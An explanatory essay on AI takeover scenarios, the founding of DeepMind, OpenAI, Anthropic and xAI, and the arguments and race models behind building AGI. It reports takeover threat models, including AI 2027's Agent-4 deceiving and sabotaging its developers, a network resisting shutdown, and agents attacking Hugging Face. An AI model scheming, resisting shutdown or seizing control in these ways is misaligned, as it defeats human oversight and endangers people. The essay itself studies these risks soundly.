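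Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, an explainer from September 2026, gives two examples of how the last step might go. The system could spread a hidden biological weapon and trigger it later, or trick two nuclear powers into a war. Skynet starts a nuclear war in almost the same way in *Terminator 2*.

This scenario depends on one AI system getting far ahead of both people and other AI systems. If several systems had similar abilities, each might limit what the others could do, but they might also cooperate against people. Paul Christiano argued in 2019 that sudden disempowerment was unlikely, and he expected a "slow-rolling catastrophe" instead.

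### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any AI system rebelling:

1. A company replaces some of its staff with AI because it is cheaper and faster, and competitors have to do the same or lose business.
2. Less money reaches people as wages, so companies have less reason to make what people want.
3. Governments get more of their taxes from AI profits and use AI for administration and policing, so they depend less on their citizens.
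4. Companies use their growing wealth to win laws and public support for more automation.
5. People still vote, shop and protest, but to little effect. In the worst case they can no longer afford food or energy.

The argument is that economies and governments serve people largely because they need them. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States that live on oil revenue don't need their citizens' taxes, so they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and ignore everyone else. In the scenario, aligning every AI system with its owner's wishes would not be enough to prevent the outcome.

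Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this future to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. They also suggest that engaging virtual worlds could remain cheap after necessities become expensive. Some people might therefore live in something like the Matrix because it is the best option they can still afford.

Automation has usually made people richer, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI may do the complex work too. Voters might notice and stop this, but a remedy in one part of society could cause trouble in another. For example, if the government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

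Both answers require AI to replace people in nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies and armies still needed people for some essential work, those people would keep some bargaining power.

Kulveit and colleagues believe intervention is still possible, and suggest measures including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue and limits on AI systems' ownership of assets. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same route, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot meet their basic needs. It concludes that managing this risk would depend in large part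 on how society adopts AI and provides for people, not only on AI development.

### A small group seizes power

People could also use obedient AI to take control of everyone else. In this scenario, a company or government develops AI well ahead of its rivals'. Before openly seizing power, it uses the AI to replace soldiers, police and officials, who might refuse its orders. It then uses the AI to watch its opponents and break up protests before they grow.

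Even totalitarian states need humans to staff their security forces, Kulveit and colleagues note, and those humans can disobey, overthrow the government or stand aside while others do. Automation would weaken this check on governments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness for Elon Musk at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. OpenAI's founders had feared that a rival would use such an advantage to rule.

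In this scenario the AI does what its owners want, so the danger is misuse. Misuse becomes an existential risk only if the owners' rule is permanent and drastically limits humanity's future. That is conceivable because AI could prevent revolts and coups, the two usual ways of ending a dictatorship.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell a much more detailed story. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. The main characters are a fictional American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent:

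- **Early 2026:** OpenBrain uses an AI system, Agent-1, to improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI.
- **January 2027:** Agent-2 triples the pace. China later steals a copy.
- **June 2027:** Hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-3 do most of the research, and OpenBrain makes about a year's algorithmic progress every month.
- **September 2027:** Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. Its training has rewarded success more reliably than honesty, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself.
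- **October 2027:** Researchers have found signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, but no proof. Someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with DeepCent only two months behind.

The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, superintelligent systems marginalise people and, in the 2030s, exterminate them for being inconvenient. In the "slowdown" ending, humans remain in control. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on the institute's website, praises the scenario but calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown relies on "wildly optimistic miracles".

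*AI 2027* combines parts of the other scenarios. OpenBrain keeps giving Agent-4 more responsibility, including for the company's cybersecurity, so Agent-4 doesn't have to break out of its data centre. The White House worries that OpenBrain itself is becoming too powerful.

*AI 2027* drew on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The exercises can expose gaps in a plot, but they cannot show how a superintelligence would behave, and the authors warn that their forecast is much less well grounded after 2026. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail gives critics something specific to check, but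 also makes the whole story less likely to come true.

### The six scenarios compared

| Scenario | Cause | Speed | Fate of humans | When people could still intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Terminator* and its sequel | A defence network resists shutdown | 25 days from activation to nuclear war | Most die, and the survivors fight on | Before giving the network control of weapons |
| *The Matrix* | Humans lose a war with intelligent machines | Not stated | Most live in pods, inside a simulation | Before losing the war; afterwards, only a few free people can resist |
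| Sudden takeover | One system with harmful goals gains a decisive lead | Abrupt once it acts, perhaps after long deception | Death or permanent loss of control | Before it gains that lead |
| Gradual disempowerment | Competition rewards replacing people with AI | Probably years or decades | Loss of influence, possibly followed by poverty or extinction | While companies and states still need people |
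| Small group seizes power | People use obedient AI against everyone else | Slow preparation, possibly a quick seizure | Life under rulers they cannot remove | While the group still needs people who can refuse orders |
| *AI 2027* | A race leads a company to trust a misaligned system | Nine months from superhuman programmer to superintelligence | Extermination in one ending, continued control in the other | October 2027, when the committee can still stop using Agent-4 |

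The last column shows the biggest difference between the films and the research scenarios. Both films begin after the machines have won, but people still have a good chance of defeating them because a film about a resistance needs one. In the four research scenarios, people have to act while the machines are still useful and the evidence of danger is incomplete.

### "Terminator" as a warning

On 28 April 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. He told the jury that AI "could kill us all", according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. "We don't want to have a 'Terminator' outcome," he said. He wanted one like *Star Trek*, a television series about a prosperous future in which people explore space with advanced technology. SecurityWeek reported that the judge had told the lawyers the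 trial was not about the safety risks of AI, but Musk raised them anyway.

There is a good case for explaining the risk through stories. The nine jurors did not need to know what instrumental convergence was to understand what Musk feared, and *Terminator 2* does show a machine resisting shutdown. Stories can also reach people who would never read a technical paper. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the material for *AI 2027* in an engaging style, and Vice President JD Vance read the result, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), though that doesn't mean it persuaded him. In July 2026, the group that produced *AI 2027* used the attention to propose an international agreement that would delay superintelligence until 2040.

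The argument against using film references is that they invite people to dismiss the danger as fiction. In *AI 2027*, officials underestimate AI partly because superintelligence "sounds like science fiction". The references can also direct attention to the wrong danger. The Hindustan Times explainer says that people who fear an AI catastrophe aren't usually worried about robots actively trying to exterminate humanity. It illustrates a gradual loss of control with *WALL-E*, in which machines look after people who have become helpless.

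Another weakness of Musk's contrast is that gradual disempowerment could look like *Star Trek* for years. Kulveit and colleagues describe an early stage of rapid growth, new technology and apparent prosperity. During this stage, people steadily lose their say in how the economy works, which someone watching for killer robots would not notice.

Stories may also affect AI systems themselves, since language models learn from what people write. *AI 2027* suggests that this is why science-fiction clichés turn up in how real systems behave. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. People published their conversations with it, the text entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave like Sydney. This is evidence about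 published chatbot conversations, but it does not show that *The Terminator* has made any AI system more dangerous.

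## How the belief led to DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

To understand why people who feared AI founded companies to build it, it helps to ask what they had said about the danger beforehand, who they feared would build AGI first, and what they decided to do. The evidence is uneven. OpenAI's founders argued by email, and a lawsuit later made many of those emails public, while accounts of how DeepMind and Anthropic began rely more on what people remembered years later.

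### DeepMind

Shane Legg was thinking about human-level AI years before he co-founded DeepMind. He told TIME in 2023 that more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, he had read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. In 2003 he started a PhD in Lugano, Switzerland, to learn more. His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won a $10,000 prize that bore the name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In 2009, as a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, he met Demis Hassabis, another researcher there. They started DeepMind the next year with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis.

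Legg set out his fears in detail in 2011, a year after the company began, in an email interview on LessWrong. Besides his estimate of "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction soon after human-level AI, he gave a 10% chance that such AI would arrive by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2050. He ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. If a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of people, he expected it to do so efficiently and thought prolonged suffering unlikely. The interview doesn't prove what Legg believed when he founded DeepMind, but by then he had already written his thesis and, by his own account, made his prediction.

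The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build AGI. Legg called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was, let alone on how a human-level system would work, and he thought any abstract analysis of its safety would be very shaky until they understood AGI concretely. His answer gave someone who feared AGI a reason to work on it. It also separated him from the Singularity Institute, which had turned most of its research to the theory of friendly AI.

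Legg said too few people took the risk seriously, but he worried more that once mainstream researchers did, large companies or governments might panic in secret and start an arms race. He named no company that he feared would get there first. Hassabis had a plan that might have avoided an arms race. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, he hoped to bring the best AI developers together in a single team. Mallaby calls this the "singleton" scenario, meaning roughly one project without serious rivals. He writes that Hassabis imagined elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on safe superintelligence. The idea borrowed from the Manhattan Project's secret site in New Mexico and from the space station in *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel about a boy the military trains to fight aliens.

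Hassabis also had a scientific motive, unrelated to danger. Mallaby portrays him as a pure scientist who values knowledge for its own sake and wants to surpass Newton and Einstein in understanding reality. Hassabis also identifies with Ender, because he wants a pivotal role when two kinds of intelligence meet, but the reviewer doubts that he can be both a pure scientist and an Ender. Mallaby says that Hassabis never belonged to the "Singularity crowd", so fear probably explains less of his decision than of Legg's. The difference hardly mattered at first. Hassabis wanted to build AGI and Legg thought that nobody could make it safe without understanding it, so they could easily start a company together.

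Legg recalled talking to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it posed. He wanted to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told TIME that conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future. Both spoke in 2023, when such worries had become respectable, but their accounts agree with what Legg had said in 2011.

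Some of DeepMind's early money came from Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel, who both already knew the argument that AI could end human control. Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because it was so contrarian. By late 2012 he had decided that DeepMind was too expensive and too mainstream to deserve more. *Book review* treats the complaint about price as understandable but calls "too mainstream" bizarre for that date. DeepMind ran short of money, and Hassabis disliked spending time raising it.

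Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, who had already invested in the company, also tried to buy it, allegedly to safeguard it for humanity. Hassabis had hoped to keep his team apart from the world, but he sold to Google in 2014, mainly because it credibly promised enough compute. Musk may have helped cause the sale by boasting about his investment to Google's Larry Page.

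### OpenAI

Musk says OpenAI exists because of an argument he had with Page. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026) reported his testimony that Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's. Musk also told the jury that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time, and that "There was no counterbalance."

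Musk said this under oath, but he was suing OpenAI, and presenting the company as a moral cause that others had betrayed helped his case. He was also describing a private conversation more than ten years after it happened. *Book review* mentions the same disagreement with Page but gives a less flattering reason for Musk's hostility to DeepMind. Musk had recognised Hassabis's ability early but turned against him in 2014, when DeepMind rejected his bid. He began calling Hassabis an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. Musk could have made the same decision out of wounded pride instead of fear.

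Sam Altman's views are better documented because he wrote them down at the time. In a February 2015 post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He thought other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human. In the second part, which *Linkpost* reprints with the first, he discussed what to do. At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, and had no AI laboratory of his own to promote.

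On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would try to recruit many of the fifty or so best researchers. The technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, but the researchers would earn as much as people at a successful start-up if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. Altman's message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails that came out through Musk's lawsuit or that OpenAI published in 2024.

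In that exchange, Altman did not say what he thought Google would do with AGI, and Musk did not ask. By 24 June Altman had a fuller plan, with a mission to "create the first general AI" and use it to give power to individuals, which he thought the safest kind of future. He wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement" and proposed starting with seven to ten people in a spare building. He also suggested delaying a public letter about regulation until the project was under way. Musk agreed to all of it. From the earliest plans, then, Altman wanted OpenAI to reach AGI before anyone else, rather than only study the danger or warn about it.

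Hassabis and Altman had both imagined a Manhattan Project for AI. But the original gathered leading scientists in one place, and a second AI lab would divide them. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, who was organising the new laboratory, hoped it could enter the field as a neutral group and shift the discussion towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk's reply the same evening was more competitive. He wanted to announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google or Facebook was spending, and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not.

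On 11 December, the day of the announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI huge counter-offers to kill the project, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. An hour later he wrote that everyone felt great, and that DeepMind unfortunately did not have "do the right thing" on its side. That afternoon Musk told the new staff that organisations they knew well outgunned OpenAI by a ridiculous margin, but that "we have right on our side and that counts for a lot". This was partly a sales pitch, since both men were trying to keep recruits, but they also made the same moral claim to each other in private.

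In public the founders described a somewhat different danger from the one in Altman's blog post. In a joint interview with Musk, Altman said that many AIs would probably be able to stop the occasional bad actor, but that nothing could counteract a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else if it went wrong or a "Dr. Evil" got hold of it. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quoted the interview and objected that people on both sides of the argument talked about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, as if it were a microwave. The founders feared both that people would lose control of a machine and that one person or company would control it, and a rival laboratory mainly addressed the second fear.

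Musk sounded more agitated in his emails of early 2016. On 19 February he told his co-founders that the probability of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" rose every year and would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Two days later Brockman asked him how much to pay new researchers, since competitors paid far more. One candidate earned $800,000 a year at Facebook, while OpenAI was offering new staff a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. Musk answered that they should do whatever it took. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In April someone at The New York Times asked him to respond to Zuckerberg, who had called his fears hysterical. Musk wrote to an aide that they had created OpenAI because no single company or person should control AI.

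Musk's private emails match his intended public answer, so his fear of DeepMind was not just a public position. His claim that DeepMind had a philosophy of one mind ruling the world is harder to confirm. The closest thing in Mallaby's account is Hassabis's hope for a singleton, which was an idea about safety. But a single project without rivals would also have held enormous power, and Musk had good reason to ask who would control it. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, gave the simpler explanation that Musk cared about winning the AI race with Google. Musk's orders to outbid DeepMind for researchers fit both explanations. The archive contains only what the parties disclosed, with some passages blacked out, and missing messages might support either side.

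### Anthropic

Dario Amodei's recorded views on the danger predate OpenAI. On 27 October 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he took part in a discussion with Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science. MIRI (2014) summarised their disagreements, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is the 62-page transcript. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, so its wording is not exact, though the participants all approved the summary. Karnofsky said at the start that he had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad, but he did not really know what the institute was doing or why.

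Amodei spent much of the discussion arguing that the danger was easier to avoid than Yudkowsky thought. Yudkowsky described an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, it can do this only by making people happy, and its programmers see it produce happiness thousands of times without learning that smiles are its goal. Once it is powerful enough, it covers everything in smiley faces instead. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI". He said it would need a very detailed model of what causes smiling to make people smile at all, and it would be weird for programmers to combine that model with such a brittle goal. He also suggested that many AIs capable of ending the world would make some basic mistake about the world first, because there might be a correlation between being safe and actually working. Yudkowsky answered that although an AI has to work to be safe, it can work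 without being safe.

They came closest to the root of their disagreement when they discussed transparency, or how easily people can see what an AI is doing and why. Amodei thought people could inspect the internal state of a system that only answered questions. If it predicted that its plan would destroy the Earth, they could reject the plan and change the design. Yudkowsky expected the system's explanations to be too long and obscure for people to follow. He imagined people asking the system what would happen if they switched it off, and being told that nanobots would consume the Earth in 19 years. Amodei said they should still switch it off unless they were very confident in its honesty and values. He called transparency the linchpin of the debate. Eight years later, Anthropic's founders included interpretable systems in their stated purpose.

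Amodei was also more hopeful about other people. He and Karnofsky thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety. He pointed out that NASA took asteroids seriously, and he believed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky thought governments could not handle AI. Amodei predicted that Google would probably build a system with human-level vision within perhaps 10 or 20 years, but he did not say he feared Google or any other company.

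Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites this discussion as proof that Amodei was talking about the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity before he worked in technology. It does prove that, and Amodei argued in enough detail to show that he took the question seriously. But he gave no probability of a catastrophe and took the less alarming side on most points, so the discussion doesn't show that he expected one.

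By 2017 Amodei was a research scientist at OpenAI and had become more worried about how companies would behave. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), notes from that July, describes him as concerned about AI risk. He thought the most valuable safety research was also useful for solving present problems, and that people could do it like any other machine learning research. In a podcast later that month he said OpenAI's safety team was so far himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. According to Alexander, he told the host he feared an arms race in which companies competed to develop AGI first and neglected safety. He hoped they would cooperate instead, even as more organisations joined in.

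That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how OpenAI might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. It could build a coalition of AI laboratories, which would eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO to ensure the technology was used safely. Hedley later told The New Yorker that Brockman did not understand how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking how to raise more money and win. Alexander, who quotes the interview, says this incident and several like it turned Amodei against Brockman.

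Hedley was recalling a meeting from about nine years earlier, and Brockman's emails from the period make his position less clear. In July 2017 Musk warned that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman replied that OpenAI should turn from a nonprofit into a for-profit company and eventually into a "Government project", with question marks in place of a date. In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. Musk was a donor who cared about safety and was threatening to withdraw, so Brockman had a reason to stress safety.

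The same email contains a plan for winning. Brockman wanted custom hardware, a massive data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017. He believed OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Someone who believed that could sincerely see an OpenAI victory as the safest outcome, and might have little patience with a coalition that would let competitors catch up.

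Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and colleagues including Chris Olah and Jack Clark left at about the same time. Outsiders did not know why. Writing nearly six years later, Alexander says that Amodei had led a pro-safety faction against Brockman's pro-business faction, and that Brockman usually won. Alexander is not neutral, since he wrote his essay to prove that AI company leaders are sincere in their warnings. But he doesn't flatter Amodei either. He calls him "anxious to the point of paranoia" and says he constantly insisted that their work was too dangerous to release. Brockman's side could have seen Amodei as a nervous executive holding back a company that needed results to raise money.

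If Alexander is right, Amodei was most worried by the conduct of his own employer, OpenAI. The belief that AI could end human control was compatible with more than one response, and the people who left the company did not all choose the same one. Christiano, who had worked on safety with Amodei, founded a nonprofit to study alignment, while Amodei and the others who started Anthropic in 2021 chose to build their own frontier systems.

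### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk's second AI company also followed a quarrel. On 31 January 2018 he wrote to his OpenAI co-founders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". The next day he endorsed a proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, and use Tesla's revenue to pay for the research. He thought this was OpenAI's only hope of competing with Google, and that even then the chance of success was small. The merger never happened, and he left OpenAI's board that year. In 2023 he launched xAI as a competitor.

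Musk's fears when he founded xAI are less well documented than his fears in 2015. At the trial in 2026, he said that AI could be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. He compared it to a very smart child, whom a parent cannot control once it grows up but can raise to be honest and good. His lawyer said that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft had violated every commitment OpenAI had made to the world. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, OpenAI answered that Musk had sued out of sour grapes, to undercut its growth and strengthen xAI. Each side had an obvious interest in its version. *Book review* calls Musk's old fear of a big corporation controlling AI strange to read about now that he has merged his own AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate.

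Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, left and co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The new company promised to make only one product, which implied that others would distract it from safety. OpenAI had many products by then, but the promise included no accusation against OpenAI, so it is only indirect evidence that Sutskever distrusted the company.

### Distrust among the founders

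OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google and DeepMind. People who had helped build OpenAI later founded Anthropic and xAI. The evidence that distrust of an earlier company played a part is strongest for OpenAI, because Altman named Google in writing before he had hired anyone. For Anthropic, the evidence comes mainly from later recollection, and for xAI, largely from the two sides of a lawsuit. DeepMind's founders had no earlier company of this kind to distrust.

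OpenAI's founders were suspicious of one another within two years of starting it. In the summer of 2017 they began negotiating over control of a planned for-profit company. That July, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment with the right algorithm might have a real chance of producing AGI. Whoever ran the company at that point might control the most powerful technology in the world.

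On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could choose to become a dictator. Musk had said he did not want to control AGI, but they believed the negotiation had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him. They had doubts about Altman too, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of making money had influenced their own decisions. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he'd had enough. He said he would give no more money until they made a firm commitment to stay, because otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up.

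The email is unusually good evidence because Sutskever and Brockman wrote it privately at the time and criticised themselves in it. The argument for competing with DeepMind had been that nobody should be able to control AGI alone, and in the email they applied that argument to OpenAI's own leaders.

Hassabis also had reason to feel betrayed. In Mallaby's account, quoted in *Book review*, Hassabis invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman in good faith to a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The two men listened to DeepMind's plans, then used what they had heard to double-cross him by backing OpenAI. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for the book, and Musk might describe the meeting differently. Mallaby writes that for people who believed in a single careful project, the founding of OpenAI was like the serpent bringing evil into the Garden of Eden.

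By January 2018 even an attempt at cooperation could look like a rival's manoeuvre. That month Brockman sent Musk a list of possible board members for OpenAI, including the head of the Partnership on AI, an organisation in which AI companies and charities discuss responsible practice. Brockman wrote that she would bring a lot of outside credibility, but added that Hassabis had originally created the partnership "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

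## The reasons given for building it anyway

Distrust among the founders explains why there are several frontier AI companies, but not why people who feared AI thought they should build it. They have given five main reasons: someone will build it regardless, a careful developer should get there first, safety research needs the most capable models, a leading company can influence its rivals and governments, and the benefits justify the risk. Someone can accept one of these reasons without accepting the others, and few founders have relied on all five equally.

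### Someone will build it regardless

Altman's 2015 email to Musk began from the claim that AI would be developed anyway. This assumes that many organisations have the knowledge, money and motive to build AGI, and that any one of them withdrawing would hardly change when it arrives. If both assumptions are true, a person who refuses to take part loses any influence over the result without preventing it. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

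Every founder who says that someone will build it anyway is part of that "someone". Each can truthfully say that the others would carry on without him, but if they all stopped, it might be many years before anyone else could build it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) argued that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable.

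Scientists have held back before. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, record that the moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines.

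Defenders of the argument can reply that the microbiologists needed only one profession to agree, and for less than a year, while a halt to AGI would need competing companies and mutually suspicious governments to agree and keep agreeing. That is a large difference, but Amodei no longer treats the pace as fixed. In September he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. If that is possible, people can still influence whether AGI is built in 2028 or 2048, even if somebody is bound to build it eventually, and many safety problems might look different by the later date.

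A long, verified halt to large training runs would disprove the claim. So would the closure of a leading company, if its rivals then took years longer to reach the same point. Neither has happened. Failed negotiations would support the claim, but less strongly if the people who called agreement impossible were the ones who had to agree.

### A careful developer should get there first

This argument also assumes that whoever builds AGI first will have great influence over how it turns out, that careful developers run a lower risk of catastrophe, that a new company will stay careful while it competes, and that its arrival won't make everyone else hurry too much. OpenAI's founders reasoned this way about Google. Anthropic has described its position as "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier. A commenter on the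 forum Hacker News, kouteiheika, quoted that passage to mock it and answered that the real risk was that the rich and powerful would monopolise the technology.

Amodei is more guarded. In his November essay, he denied that his strategy meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he does apply the argument to countries, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first.

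In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that it hardly matters who builds superintelligence first. If nobody knows how to make it safe, a careful developer will lose control of it almost as surely as a careless one. Amodei replied to this way of thinking in November. He argued that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, so AI is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

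That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because the size of the difference also matters, and some of the evidence about it comes from Amodei. In his September essay, he warned against dismissing the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

A company that starts out careful may also become less careful. Andy Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, complained in his notes on Anthropic's essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that the essay did not discuss incentives. He wrote that founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster, so a claim that they would resist needed a long justification.

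Fear of who might win a race has led scientists to join one before. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. By Bostrom and colleagues' account, this led to Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, which continued. Founders who enter a race because of a rival may likewise be unable to stop it if they change their minds about the rival.

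### How another careful company can raise the risk

Whether a careful company should enter depends on how much it could lower the risk of catastrophe by building AGI first and how much it would raise that risk by joining the race. As an invented example, suppose the risk is 30% if a careless company builds AGI first and 20% if a careful one does. Suppose each new entrant also adds 3 percentage points, whoever wins, because it makes everybody hurry.

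At first there is only a careless company, and the risk that AI ends human control is 30%. A careful company, whose AI would carry a 20% risk, then enters with a 50% chance of winning. This would lower the overall risk to 25%, but the added competition makes development hastier, which raises it to 28%. That is still 2 points lower than before, so the careful company's founders can honestly say that entering made the world safer.

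If four careful companies each reason this way, and one of them is certain to beat the careless company, the risk is 20% plus 3 points for each of the four, or 32%, which is higher than if none of them had entered. The first company's entry lowers the risk by 5 points through its chance of winning, but also adds 3 points. The other three together lower the risk by only another 5 points, by raising the chance of a careful winner from 50% to 100%, and add 9 points.

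Entry helps only if

*chance of winning × safety advantage > added race risk*

The safety advantage here is 10 points and the added race risk is 3, so a company needs a better than 30% chance of winning. Beating another careful company makes nobody safer, so when other careful companies are already competing, only the chance of winning in place of a careless company counts. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the safety advantage is close to zero and no chance of winning is high enough.

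The example also assumes that somebody will build AGI. If there had been a one-in-five chance that governments would stop the careless company, the risk at the start would have been 24%. A new entrant with the same care and skill as in the original example would then have raised the risk to 28% if it made stopping politically impossible.

### A model of the race

The 3 points in the example stand for something that can be derived from a model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety competing teams would give up for speed. Each team has a level of ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster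 with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

Consider *n* teams that don't know anyone's ability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains *se*ε/µ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut has made disaster more likely, which costs it ε/*n*. The two balance when

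*s* = µ/(*en*)

or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both lower *s*. A high µ raises it, because a skilled team then gains little from cutting corners.

Knowledge of ability makes the race more dangerous. With enmity at 1 and µ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
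| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

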